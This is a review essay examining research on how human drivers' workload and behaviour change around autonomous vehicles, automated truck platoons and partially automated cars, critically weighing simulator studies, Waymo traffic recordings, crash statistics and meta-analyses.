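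Younger drivers followed autonomous vehicles more closely than human-driven ones, which fits the idea of greater confidence. Time headway is the number of seconds between one vehicle passing a point and the next vehicle reaching it. Drivers under about 35 left 18% less headway behind autonomous vehicles, while older drivers left 2% more. Headways in the experiment averaged between 2.3 and 2.8 seconds. At 65 miles per hour, cutting a 2.5-second headway by 18% brings a car about 13 metres closer and gives the driver almost half a second less to react.

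The split by age matches what participants said after the drive. In the younger group, 38% said they were unconcerned about following an autonomous vehicle, while nobody in the older group did. However, the researchers chose the cutoff of 34.5 years after seeing where the answers separated, and a cutoff chosen this way often fits new data less well. The older group must also have been small, since the average age of all participants was 27.

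Headway also depends on how the car in front is driven. Drivers have good reason to leave more room behind a car whose speed keeps changing, whether a person or a computer is driving it. The result therefore can't show whether younger drivers trusted the technology or were responding to the steadier speed of the car ahead.

### Which drivers feel more anxious?

Ma and Zhang asked whether the answer depends on the kind of driver. They used a questionnaire about aggressive driving to recruit 12 aggressive, 12 moderate and 12 defensive drivers, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. The COVID-19 pandemic ruled out the simulator experiment they had planned, so participants watched recorded drives at home, supervised over Zoom, and imagined they were driving.

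The scenes came from reports of real crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California, and nine of the ten took place at intersections. In six scenes the viewer's car followed another vehicle. In the other four the video stopped just before showing what the other vehicle would do, and the viewer had to choose, for example, between waiting and turning left in front of it. Everyone saw both an autonomous and a human-driven version, and the researchers told them beforehand which one was coming. The autonomous vehicles were purple and the human-driven ones blue.

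The two kinds of vehicle had the same average speeds and braking rates, although the autonomous one slowed more smoothly. The main difference was that the researchers had programmed the autonomous vehicle to drive more defensively, so it slowed down more often than many drivers would expect.

After each scene in which they followed a vehicle, participants rated how anxious, comfortable, alert and safe they felt on scales from 0 to 8. Aggressive and moderate drivers felt significantly more anxious and less comfortable behind the autonomous vehicle, and aggressive drivers also felt less safe. Among defensive drivers, Ma and Zhang found no significant differences and concluded that the type of vehicle had little effect on this group.

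That conclusion goes further than the data support. A significant difference in two groups and none in the third doesn't show that driving style matters, because with 12 people in each group, a real effect can easily fall short of significance in one of them by chance. The right test is whether the *change* in anxiety, from human-driven to autonomous, differs between the groups. Ma and Zhang ran that test and got a p-value of 0.43, so differences between the groups at least as large as theirs would turn up 43% of the time even if style had no influence on the change. The equivalent tests for comfort and safety were not significant either. The data do support the simpler finding that these 36 people, taken together, felt more anxious and less comfortable behind the autonomous vehicle.

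Anxiety may accompany workload, but it is not the same thing. Alertness is probably the closest of the four ratings to mental effort, and it did not differ significantly between vehicles (p = 0.06). Participants also watched a video rather than driving, so their ratings leave out steering and braking, the part of the work that an unpredictable vehicle would affect most.

The interviews afterwards help to explain the anxiety. Aggressive drivers tended to say that the autonomous vehicles were too cautious and took too long to decide. Four of them said this caution made the vehicles unpredictable, since they themselves would have acted differently. Four defensive drivers said they had been more careful around the autonomous vehicles because they couldn't communicate with them in some situations. That extra care takes effort, which a question about anxiety might not detect. Seven of the 36 drivers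 saw no difference between autonomous and human-driven vehicles.

### Overtaking a line of automated trucks

Automated truck platoons may present drivers with a new kind of obstacle. In a platoon, several trucks linked by radio follow one another at a short, constant distance. For a driver trying to get past, they form a single moving obstacle that can be more than 100 metres long.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Overtaking automated truck platoons*, studied this in a simulator at Tongji University in Shanghai with 35 drivers aged 21 to 52. They drove on a simulated motorway with two lanes in each direction and a limit of 120 km/h. To discourage them from staying behind the trucks, the researchers asked them to imagine they had half an hour to catch a train. The platoons had three or five trucks, 5 or 25 metres apart, travelling at 80 or 100 km/h. In half the scenes, a car ahead in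 the overtaking lane matched the driver's speed, so that waiting for it to clear the trucks wouldn't help.

Each driver met all 16 combinations, plus four scenes in which the car ahead braked suddenly. After every completed overtaking, they rated their workload aloud on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, here on a scale from 0 to 10. These are the averages for the 16 ordinary scenes:

| What changed | Lower-rated version | Higher-rated version |
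|---|---|---|
| Platoon speed | 80 km/h: 3.33 | 100 km/h: 3.86 |
| Car ahead | Absent: 3.34 | Present: 3.84 |
| Number of trucks | Three: 3.39 | Five: 3.77 |

The distance between the trucks did not significantly affect the ratings (p = 0.105). The effects in the table were reliable but modest. An ordinary car in the way added about as much workload as a 20 km/h increase in the trucks' speed.

The drivers who struggled most may be missing from these results. The reported statistics imply that only 19 of the 35 drivers were included in the analysis of the ratings, probably because it required a completed overtaking in every scene. Many drivers gave up at least once, and completion fell to 75.7% with five trucks, 25-metre gaps and a car ahead. Drivers who found the manoeuvre too difficult and dropped back gave no rating for it.

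In a later paper, *Using psychophysiological metrics for understanding drivers' mental workload and visual attention*, Lin, Chen and Ozturk (2026) measured bodily signals while varying the same four factors, also with 35 drivers. They may well have used data from the same experiment. Drivers had a higher average heart rate and wider pupils when the gap between trucks was 5 metres than when it was 25 metres, which the researchers interpret as higher mental workload.

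The tight formation affected drivers' physical responses but did not reliably affect their ratings. This may be because the manoeuvres differed in length. Passing a platoon with 25-metre gaps took 38 seconds on average, against 32 seconds with 5-metre gaps, because the line of trucks was longer. Looking back, a driver might give a short, intense manoeuvre the same score as a longer, milder one, whereas heart rate averaged over the manoeuvre would reflect only its intensity. The pupils may also have responded partly to light, since a nearly unbroken row of trucks fills the view differently from a spaced one.

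Reaction times give some support to the idea that tight gaps take up attention. When the car ahead braked suddenly, drivers beside a platoon with 5-metre gaps took 2.25 seconds to brake, compared with 1.75 seconds for drivers beside one with 25-metre gaps. Lin and colleagues suggest that people look at such a small gap instead of the road ahead because it is so unusual. There were only five crashes, and the slower reactions did not lead to more of them. Workload ratings in these emergencies did not depend on the gap.

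All 16 combinations in both papers involved automated platoons, so the experiments cannot show that automated trucks are more demanding to pass than human-driven ones. Lin and colleagues report that drivers scanned less widely from side to side near the platoon than at baseline, but a long line of human-driven trucks might well have the same effect. Earlier research they cite found that overtaking a single ordinary truck can affect a driver's workload. A convoy of human-driven trucks at normal distances would have been a useful comparison.

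Even so, automation makes 5-metre gaps practical at motorway speeds. If the gaps themselves make the platoon more demanding to drive past, automation has added to other drivers' workload, although a person in one of the trucks may have less to do. Operators could reduce the effect by widening the gaps, but that would make the platoon longer and harder to pass.

The 2026 paper also found that drivers' workload fell over repeated encounters with the platoons. The drivers were getting used to the platoons, but also to the simulator and to overtaking in it. The study had no comparison group that repeatedly overtook ordinary trucks, so it can't show how much of the drop came from getting used to platoons.

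### Why the comparisons disagree

Only three of these experiments compare autonomous with human-driven vehicles, and they differ in almost everything that could matter.

| Experiment | How the autonomous vehicle drove | Did people know? | Result, compared with a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarì and colleagues | Negotiated a merge, erratically according to some drivers | No | More time spent looking at it, felt safe less often |
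| Wang and colleagues | Held its speed perfectly, then braked hard | Yes, from a label | Less stress during braking |
| Ma and Zhang | Slowed smoothly but often | Yes, from the researchers | More anxiety, less comfort, no reliable difference in alertness |

The results most likely differ because of how the autonomous vehicle behaved. In Oregon it was easier to predict than the human-driven car until it braked, and people were calmer behind it. In Delft many people found it harder to predict, and they watched it more. The vehicle in the videos made choices that many drivers wouldn't have made, and it caused some unease. All three results fit the idea that drivers have less to do when they can tell what another vehicle will do next, whether a person or a computer controls it. This is only a reasonable guess, because there were just three experiments and they used different tasks and measures.

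The same idea would explain why people disagree about the same vehicle. A cautious car does roughly what a defensive driver expects, but it surprises an aggressive one. If this is right, programming autonomous vehicles to be as careful as possible won't always make them easy to drive near. Ma and Zhang recommend making autonomous vehicles decide more like human drivers.

Knowing that a vehicle is autonomous can also change what people do, even when it moves like any other. Ma and Zhang describe a 2019 simulator experiment by Trende and colleagues, who told drivers that autonomous vehicles drive defensively and then had them merge in front of autonomous and human-driven cars. Both kinds of car handled alike, and drivers couldn't tell whether either would give way until after they had decided. Under time pressure, drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of the autonomous vehicles, but without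 it there was no significant difference.

The four paused videos gave a similar result. Aggressive drivers were more likely to choose the pushier option when they knew that the other vehicle was autonomous, although they had also just watched six scenes of autonomous vehicles driving cautiously. Knowing that the other car is autonomous could make driving easier, because a driver who expects it to yield has less to work out. If it doesn't yield, the driver suddenly has more to deal with and less space to react.

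However, autonomous vehicles can affect drivers who don't know that the vehicles are autonomous. The drivers in Delft thought that people were driving the other cars, but they still watched the autonomous ones for longer. Some of them treated a car's colour as a warning. One participant said that the colour helped them predict dangerous behaviour, and would overtake such a car to avoid being affected by it. A visible mark on autonomous vehicles might similarly help other drivers use what they have learned about how these vehicles behave. It might also worry drivers who would otherwise have noticed nothing, or encourage others to cut in.

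To separate the effect of knowing a car is autonomous from the effect of how it drives, researchers would need to vary the two independently. Each of four groups would encounter a car that drives either like a person or like current software, with or without a "Self-Driving" label. If only the label changed workload, the cause would be what people believe, whereas if only the driving style did, the remedy would be for engineers to change how the software drives. Scarì and colleagues propose part of this design, comparing a group that knows about the autonomous vehicles with one that doesn't.

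Novelty may have exaggerated some of the effects. Wang and colleagues note that their participants had probably never driven near a fully autonomous vehicle before and might behave differently with more exposure. The falling workload in the truck experiments suggests the same. But practice only helps if the vehicle behaves consistently. People can get used to one that always slows early, but they may still find it tiring to drive near one that behaves unpredictably.

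The three experiments also used different measures. One recorded looking time, another skin conductance and the third ratings of anxiety. None used the NASA-TLX or the detection response task. Low anxiety doesn't necessarily mean that a driver is well prepared, because someone who trusts the car in front too much might be calm but not ready to respond.

### The missing evidence from real roads

None of these experiments measured workload on a real road. Scarì and colleagues say that most research on how drivers interact with autonomous vehicles uses simulators, presumably because arranging such encounters in traffic would be risky and complicated. They add that the simulated vehicles usually follow a fixed script and don't respond to the driver. Their own simulation did respond, which is one reason to take their result seriously despite its weaknesses.

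Researchers have also studied real encounters with autonomous vehicles. In 2023, Brown and colleagues analysed public videos of them in traffic, and others have tested how closely people follow them. Videos and following distances show what drivers did but not how much effort it took. He, Sun and Yu (2025) write in *Sharing the Road*, a book about mixed traffic, that data about autonomous vehicles are still sparse.

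The gap matters more now that robotaxis are common in some cities. Their software is far more developed than a research controller in a student simulator, and it has to deal with cyclists, delivery vans and double-parked cars as well as a single merging driver. Human drivers might find robotaxis much easier to predict than the car in Delft. But robotaxis also do things that none of the scripts included, such as stopping in the road when they encounter something they cannot handle.

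The participants were also unusually young, with an average age of 26 in Delft, 27 in Oregon and in the video study, and 28 in Shanghai. Older drivers generally trust autonomous vehicles less, according to surveys that Wang and colleagues review, and in Oregon they didn't follow autonomous vehicles more closely, as younger drivers did. Older drivers may well find mixed traffic more demanding than these results suggest. People who have commuted among robotaxis for two years may find it less demanding, because they have had far more practice than participants get in an afternoon.

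## How do people change their driving around autonomous vehicles, and does that ease or add to the demand?

Drivers partly set their own task demand, for example by leaving more distance to the vehicle in front so that they have longer to respond. A driver behind a predictable autonomous vehicle may need to watch it less. But if she uses that predictability to follow closely or take a smaller gap, she has less time to respond when the vehicle does something unexpected.

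Time headway shows how much less. At 120 km/h a car covers about 33 metres a second, so a headway of 2 seconds is a distance of 67 metres, and one of 1.5 seconds is 50 metres. Suppose the vehicle in front brakes hard and the driver behind then brakes equally hard. Both need the same distance to stop, so she avoids a crash only if she starts braking before she has used up the space between them:

longest safe reaction time = distance to the vehicle ahead ÷ speed = time headway

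A driver who cuts her headway from 2 seconds to 1.5 follows 17 metres closer and has half a second less to react. In the Shanghai experiment on truck platoons, drivers took an average of 1.75 to 2.25 seconds to brake when the car ahead braked suddenly. A driver who reacts in 1.75 seconds would stop in time from a 2-second headway, but with a 1.5-second headway she would need about 8 more metres. On most trips nobody brakes that hard, so the shorter headway may never feel like extra work.

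### Following distances on real roads

People seem to follow autonomous vehicles more closely. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) describes a 2023 analysis of recorded traffic in which Zhang and colleagues found that drivers kept shorter and steadier headways behind autonomous vehicles than behind human-driven ones. In 2022, Wen and colleagues also found shorter headways, but more volatile driving, in recordings made by Waymo's cars, according to *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026).

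That disagreement matters for workload because volatile driving takes more pedal corrections than keeping a steady headway. The recordings consistently show that drivers leave themselves less time, but they conflict on whether drivers have less to do.

Car-following may depend more on whether the follower is human or automated than on the type of vehicle ahead. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) fitted one car-following model to recordings of all four pairings of human-driven and automated vehicles. Most of the fitted values, such as how hard the follower accelerates and brakes, depended mainly on the type of follower. The clearest exception was the minimum following distance, which tended to be small for people behind automated vehicles. Lyu and colleagues warn that the fitted values also reflect the roads where the recordings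 were made, so they aren't a pure measure of drivers' preferences.

### Longer headways without a change of habits

Average headways can change even if every driver behaves as before. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, tested 63 drivers, mostly young university students, in a virtual-reality simulator at the University of New South Wales. Each drove the same stretch of motorway up to four times, in random order, with automated trucks making up about 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the other traffic. Drivers spent 28.5% of their following time at headways under 1.5 seconds when the share of automated trucks was lowest, and 18.1% when it was highest.

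Drivers kept longer headways behind trucks than behind cars, whatever the mix of traffic. Their headways were under 1.5 seconds for 28.3% of the time they spent behind cars and 13.2% of the time they spent behind trucks. Neither figure changed reliably as trucks became more common, so there is little sign that the automated trucks made people more careful. Drivers did spend more of their following time behind trucks, from 7.8% in the lightest truck traffic to 47.6% in the heaviest.

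A rough calculation partly supports this explanation. If drivers had kept the same headways behind each type of vehicle, the extra time behind trucks would have lowered the total from about 27% to 21%, accounting for 6 points of the 10-point drop. The rest reflects slightly longer headways behind both cars and trucks when trucks were most common, a change small enough that it could be due to chance.

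The longer headways did not make the drive feel easier. Drivers' NASA-TLX workload ratings and heart rates did not vary with the share of trucks. Drivers still directed about 41% of the glances that the eye tracker could assign to a target at other vehicles, but they looked at trucks more and cars less.

Every truck in the experiment was automated, so drivers could equally have left longer headways because of the trucks' size, especially since a 15-metre truck fills much of the view in a headset. Chen and colleagues cite road studies in which people followed vans and light trucks *more* closely than cars, so headways in real traffic might even shorten. The experiment is most useful as a warning about statistics on mixed traffic, because the average headway can move by several points when the vehicles change, even if the drivers stay the same.

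### Cutting in front of a Waymo

When a driver cuts in, the vehicle behind has to do most of the reacting. If that vehicle is autonomous, the automation does this work, and a tight cut-in may be easier for the driver than waiting for a bigger gap.

Alhuraish and colleagues used the same type of recordings, in which Waymo's cars track the traffic around them. They searched 25,906 nine-second clips from American highways and main roads for cars that cut in just ahead of either the Waymo or a human-driven vehicle nearby, and compared the two groups. They measured the bumper-to-bumper gap as the car entered the lane.

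| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins found | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Speed differed between the groups, so the researchers also compared cut-ins ahead of vehicles travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. The medians were then 7.51 and 9.25 metres. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers that difference in about an eighth of a second, which is short compared with any driver's reaction time.

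The tightest cut-ins were rarer in front of the Waymo. Drivers who believed they could do anything to a driverless car would presumably have taken more of those gaps. The cars cutting in were also typically moving faster than the Waymo, by a median of 6.9 km/h. A faster car in front pulls away, so the gap was usually growing, although Alhuraish and colleagues describe the difference as a higher closing speed.

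The measurements also show signs of error. For the Waymo group, the median of the smallest distance during the whole lane change is 12.10 metres, which is larger than the median gap on entering the lane. That can't be right, because the lane change includes the moment of entry. Chung and colleagues, who used the same dataset, caution that it contains inaccuracies and present their own work as a demonstration of method. The result suggests that people leave Waymo's cars somewhat less room, but the two-metre figure needs confirmation from other data.

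### Do people take advantage of cars that always yield?

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller gaps. Drivers may be taking advantage of a car they know won't compete for space. Or they may have learned, perhaps without noticing, that the car brakes reliably, and so see less risk.

The argument for exploitation comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what someone else will do. Here is an invented example. A driver values getting ahead at 1 point and a near-collision at −10. If she thinks that a human driver would refuse to make room one time in five, cutting in is worth

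0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2

so she waits. If the other car always brakes, cutting in is worth 1, so she goes. In 2018 Adam Millard-Ball applied similar reasoning to people crossing in front of autonomous vehicles, and predicted that other road users would take the gap whenever the vehicle was certain to yield.

Song (2026), in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, models how drivers decide whether to cut in front of another vehicle on a motorway. Drivers in the model weigh the speed and space they would gain against the effort of the manoeuvre and the risk of conflict. The risk term almost disappears when the other vehicle is autonomous. This creates what Song calls an "exploitation window", a range of gap sizes in which drivers would cut in front of an autonomous vehicle but not a human driver. Each cut-in makes the autonomous vehicle brake, and the braking spreads backwards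 through traffic. In simulations, the effect was worst when about 45% of vehicles were autonomous, probably because a near-even mix produces the most encounters between the two kinds.

If the model is right, a driver who cuts in front of an autonomous vehicle has less to work out because she needn't guess whether it will yield, but the drivers behind have more to do because they must respond to the extra braking. However, Song assumes that drivers are certain an autonomous vehicle will yield and expect human drivers not to. These assumptions lead almost directly to drivers exploiting autonomous vehicles, so evidence that this happens has to come from real traffic.

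Some evidence suggests that people drive more assertively around automated vehicles. In a 2022 field test by Soni and colleagues, summarised by Chung and colleagues, 18 people accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways when interacting with automated vehicles. For *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, He, Xia and Dai (2025) sent observers out as passengers in driverless taxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan. In two weeks they logged 367 cases of emergency braking, some to avoid vehicles that were rushing through, which hints at similar behaviour. But they didn't count how often human drivers on those roads had to brake for the same reason, so the braking doesn't show that anyone singled out the taxis.

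The largest study offering evidence against exploitation is by Chung and colleagues, who sorted the drivers in 7,636 lane changes into cooperative and uncooperative groups. Uncooperative drivers moved over faster, at a sharper angle and with harder acceleration. By their counts, human drivers changed lanes uncooperatively in 38.6% of cases when the vehicle behind was a Waymo, compared with 43.1% when it was human-driven. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the lane changes in front of Waymos may have happened in different traffic from those in front of human-driven vehicles.

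This is compatible with the smaller gaps, since Chung and colleagues did not classify lane changes by gap size. People may move in a little closer to a Waymo but do it more gently. The same counts also give reason to doubt that autonomous vehicles always yield. When someone moved in ahead of them, Waymo's cars responded cooperatively 33.1% of the time, compared with 26.1% for human drivers. Only vehicles that slowed down markedly were classed as cooperative, so a car that had already left plenty of room would not count. Even so, drivers are unlikely to learn from this behaviour that a Waymo will always brake for them.

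Drivers' own accounts also suggest that they don't exploit automated vehicles. In Wuhan, He and colleagues asked 194 drivers how likely they were to make pushy moves, such as turning left across an oncoming vehicle just before the lights change. On average, drivers said they were slightly less likely to do this with automated vehicles than with human-driven ones in four of five situations, and equally likely in the fifth. The largest difference was 3.46 for automated vehicles against 3.65 for human-driven ones. These averages are hard to interpret because they left out everyone who answered "unlikely" or "slightly likely", and people may not admit to bad driving. Still, most of those surveyed trusted automated systems less than human drivers in an emergency, which gives them a good reason to keep their distance from automated vehicles.

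The evidence suggests that drivers leave somewhat less distance around autonomous vehicles but do not yet bully them widely. That could change as drivers gain experience with them. Waymo's dataset dates from around 2021, when few drivers had encountered a driverless car often enough to learn how it behaves.

### Who runs into whom?

If drivers follow autonomous vehicles too closely, they should rear-end them more often, and the early crash records seemed to fit this. Between September 2014 and March 2017, most reported crashes of autonomous test vehicles in California were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle struck the autonomous one, usually when it had stopped or nearly stopped. The Californian crash shares that Ma and Zhang cite are part of the same older evidence.

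Newer data also show that driverless vehicles are hit from behind much more often than they hit the vehicle ahead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used reports that companies operating driverless vehicles must file with the American road safety regulator, and compared crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes reported to police. Among rear-end crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or required a tow, there were about 12 in which a driverless vehicle struck another vehicle for every 100 in which a driverless vehicle was struck, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

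Figures per mile show that the ratio is low mainly because autonomous vehicles rarely hit anyone else, not because people hit them unusually often. *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often.

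The two sets of figures are consistent. If human drivers, over some distance, hit 100 vehicles from behind and are hit from behind 100 times themselves, Waymo's cars would hit 9 and be hit 60 times over the same distance. That is 15 vehicles hit for every 100 times a Waymo is hit, close to Jang's 12. Waymo's cars would be the ones hit in 87% of their rear-end crashes, so someone who saw only the crash reports might think they attract such crashes, although they are hit less often than human drivers are.

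Rear-end crashes also make up a large share of the total because other kinds have nearly disappeared. Waymo publishes its own counts of injury crashes alongside the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance.

| Crashes with injuries | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 340 | 13 |
| Front to rear | 139 | 73 |
| All listed types added together | 834 | 142 |

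Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's crashes and a sixth of human drivers' crashes, yet Waymo had only about half as many front-to-rear crashes as expected. These counts don't show whether the Waymo vehicle hit the other vehicle or was hit by it.

A 2025 study of Waymo's crashes found a slight increase in hits from behind in Phoenix, according to ScienceBlog. The IIHS figures also rest on only 64 police-reportable crashes of all types in driverless operation, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Still, the overall record gives no sign that drivers behind autonomous vehicles are failing to cope. But it can't show how hard they have to work to do so, because crash data don't include drivers who brake just in time.

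### What might make autonomous vehicles easier to drive near?

**More human-like driving** is the most direct remedy for vehicles that other drivers find hard to read, but it is difficult to decide which human behaviours to copy. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether autonomous vehicles should vary their behaviour a little, so that people can't count on them to give way. This unpredictability might discourage exploitation, but other drivers would have to watch the vehicles more. It seems better for a car to hold its place consistently in the situations where most human drivers would. People could then learn what it will do without being able to exploit it.

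Making autonomous vehicles accelerate and brake like people is harder to justify. In a 2021 field experiment by Mahdinia and colleagues, with only nine drivers, following an automated vehicle made people drive more steadily and lowered their estimated crash risk. Human-like driving can also be unpopular. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes a heated debate in San Francisco over Waymo's move toward more human-like driving, after its cars hit a cat and a dog.

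**Labels** save drivers from working out what kind of vehicle they are dealing with, but they also seem to trigger much of the change in behaviour. In field experiments by Zhao and colleagues in 2020, drivers followed an automated vehicle differently only when they could see that it was one. A label is therefore likely to help only if people's beliefs about autonomous vehicles are accurate. Large roof sensors already make robotaxis easy to recognise, so the choice of whether to label them has largely been made.

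**External signals**, such as a light that shows when the car is about to give way, might replace some eye contact and gestures. Researchers have mostly developed them for pedestrians, so their value to drivers is largely guesswork. They look most promising at low speed, for example when two cars meet at a narrow gap and each waits for the other. In fast traffic a driver has little time to read a new signal, and she already gets most of the information she needs from brake lights and indicators. A signal can also mislead if two drivers each think it is meant for them. And a light showing that the car will yield gives a pushy driver the certainty that Song's model requires.

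Separate lanes would remove many encounters, but autonomous vehicles would still have to enter and leave those lanes. Chen and colleagues tested this in their simulator near three pairs of motorway ramps. For three groups of drivers, they reserved the lane furthest from the ramps for automated vehicles, while a fourth group had no reserved lane. The reserved lane ran from before the entry ramp to after the exit ramp for the first group, from one ramp to the other for the second, and along only the middle of that stretch for the third.

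The groups did not differ reliably in headway, speed, near-collisions or workload. Average NASA-TLX ratings were 29.4 with the longest lane, 40.1 and 43.7 with the two shorter ones, and 36.6 with none. This order makes sense, because a short lane forces automated vehicles to change lanes where other traffic joins and leaves. However, with only 15 to 17 drivers in each group, differences of this size can easily arise by chance. The researchers had calculated that they needed 116 people for this comparison and had 63. Dedicated lanes might reduce workload, have no effect, or even raise it if the entrances are badly placed. An experiment in which each person drives every layout would test this much better.

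## Does supervising a partly automated car take less effort than driving it?

Partial automation reduces a driver's effort only if supervising the car takes less effort than steering it. A decade ago, the evidence suggested a large reduction, but nearly all of it came from simulators, and it combined results from drivers who had to keep watching with results from drivers who did not.

### The saving that simulators suggested

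*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) pooled 32 studies to compare drivers' ratings of their own workload on a scale from 0 to 100%. Ratings averaged 43.5% for manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% for highly automated driving, in which the car controls both steering and speed. All 15 studies that compared highly automated with manual driving found lower ratings under automation.

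Drivers also had more time for other things. In twelve studies, people worked at their own pace on tasks on an in-car display. They completed 12% more of these tasks with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 161% more with highly automated driving.

However, highly automated driving is a broader category than partial automation. De Winter and colleagues describe it as driving in which people no longer have to watch the road all the time, but their analysis included any system that controlled both steering and speed. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, later identified six of the automated conditions as partial automation. Ratings were 13.5 points lower in these six than in manual driving, and about 21 points lower in automated driving as a whole.

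Only one of the 15 comparisons used real vehicles, and those were military trucks whose drivers saw the road on screens. Simulator ratings may leave out much of the effort of supervising. Stapel and colleagues suspect this is why people new to automation report a large reduction in effort in simulators but did not in the team's road experiment.

One series of experiments also accounts for much of the drop. In the six of the 15 comparisons that came from Young and Stanton, the average rating fell from 61% to 15%, while in the other nine it fell from 38% to 28%. Young and Stanton's drivers also had to compare figures on a display whenever they felt able to. Steering and reading a display both require the driver's eyes, so automation relieved these drivers of a conflict that people don't have when they are only driving.

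Heart rates tended to be lower under automation too, but some experiments always began with the manual drive. Because heart rate falls as people get used to an experiment, the order of the drives could explain the difference.

### Pooling the experiments on partial automation

The 2025 meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi is specifically about partial automation. It covers 41 papers with 1,482 participants, who drove on real roads in 19 of the papers and in simulators in 22. Not every paper measured workload, so the workload analysis combines 47 results from 26 groups of drivers.

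These results were in different units, such as points on a questionnaire, milliseconds and heartbeats per minute. To combine them, Vasta and Biondi turned each one into a standardized difference:

standardized difference = (workload when driving − workload when supervising) ÷ typical variation in the measure

The standardized difference is positive when driving was more work than supervising and negative when it was less. For example, if drivers rate manual driving at 45 and supervising at 40, and the ratings typically vary by 20 points, the standardized difference is +0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

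| Type of measure | Pooled difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All measures together | 0.039 | −0.076 to 0.154 |
| Drivers' ratings | 0.226 | −0.038 to 0.489 |
| Bodily signals | −0.028 | −0.171 to 0.115 |
| Behaviour, mostly response times | −0.132 | −0.242 to −0.022 |

Overall, there was no clear difference in workload between driving and supervising. Workload ratings tended to be higher for driving, but this could be due to chance. Drivers' behaviour suggested that supervising was slightly more work, and this result was statistically significant.

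Vasta and Biondi conclude that the two kinds of driving probably impose similar workloads. This is well supported for the average, because the overall interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2, which excludes even a small average difference in either direction.

Some results may be missing from the literature. Less precise studies, such as those with few drivers, tended to report larger differences (a rank correlation of 0.34). This pattern can appear when researchers or journals leave unremarkable results unpublished. Vasta and Biondi also omitted non-significant workload results from three studies because the papers gave too few details. Including such results would probably bring the average even closer to zero.

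The test for missing results isn't conclusive, though. The usual formulas give larger standardized differences lower precision, which can produce some correlation between size and precision even if researchers have published every result.

### What an average near zero can hide

An average near zero can come from many small differences or from larger ones that cancel out. If supervising felt easier by 0.3 but slowed drivers' responses by 0.3, the average would be zero even though both had changed. The pooled results look like a milder version of this, because they differed significantly by type of measure (p < 0.001).

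The average also depends on how researchers interpret each measure. Nine of the ten behavioural results are response times from the detection response task, and Vasta and Biondi count a slower response as higher workload. If the drivers were slow because they had too little to do, −0.132 should be +0.132, and response times, like the ratings, would indicate that supervising is less work.

Blink rate is also hard to interpret. In a 2013 simulator study by Damböck and colleagues, 24 drivers rated supervising as less work than driving but blinked more while doing it. Vasta and Biondi treat more blinking as a sign of higher workload, so the study contributed one result showing lower workload and one showing higher. But people also blink more when they are tired, so the two results may not conflict.

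Brain recordings are also hard to interpret. In a 2024 road study by Figalová and colleagues, summarised by Vasta and Biondi, 30 drivers gave similar workload ratings for driving and supervising, but their brains responded less strongly to odd sounds while they were supervising. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) had found the same weaker response in a simulator while testing whether underload, or having too little to do, reduces attention even on short drives. The weaker response need not mean that supervising is demanding, because it could also come from underload.

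More recent simulator research has not resolved this. *Mind the road* (2025) reports stronger alpha and theta rhythms during partial automation than during manual driving, and interprets them as signs of underload. The same recordings would show that supervising was *more* work under the meta-analysis's rule that stronger rhythms mean higher workload. *Neural signatures of engagement in driving* (2025) instead found stronger theta when people drove than when they watched a replay of an automated drive. However, watching a replay is a poor substitute for supervising because the viewer has nothing to correct.

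The pooled figure is good evidence that partial automation does not produce a large, consistent change in the usual measures, but weaker evidence that drivers' mental effort stays the same, because some of those measures could indicate a fall in effort when it has risen, or the reverse.

### Supervising feels easier when there is something else to do

Drivers' ratings varied between studies more than chance would explain, but the other two types of measure did not. Vasta and Biondi checked whether this variation depended on drivers having a non-driving task. Each study in this comparison gave drivers such a task in both modes or in neither.

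In the five studies with a task, drivers rated manual driving as clearly more work than supervising (0.578, interval 0.308 to 0.847). In the 12 studies without a task, the ratings did not clearly differ (0.059, interval −0.262 to 0.381).

This fits the 2014 results, where workload fell most for drivers who also had a display to attend to. De Winter and colleagues cite research showing that manual drivers need to look at the road and correct their steering at least every three seconds. If the car stays in its lane by itself, the driver can finish reading a message without drifting, so reading while supervising feels much easier than reading while steering.

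A partly automated car may feel easier to drive partly because the driver is supervising it less. When she reads a message, she gives it attention that the car still needs. She may honestly rate the drive as easy, but her rating may still be a poor guide to how much work proper supervision would take.

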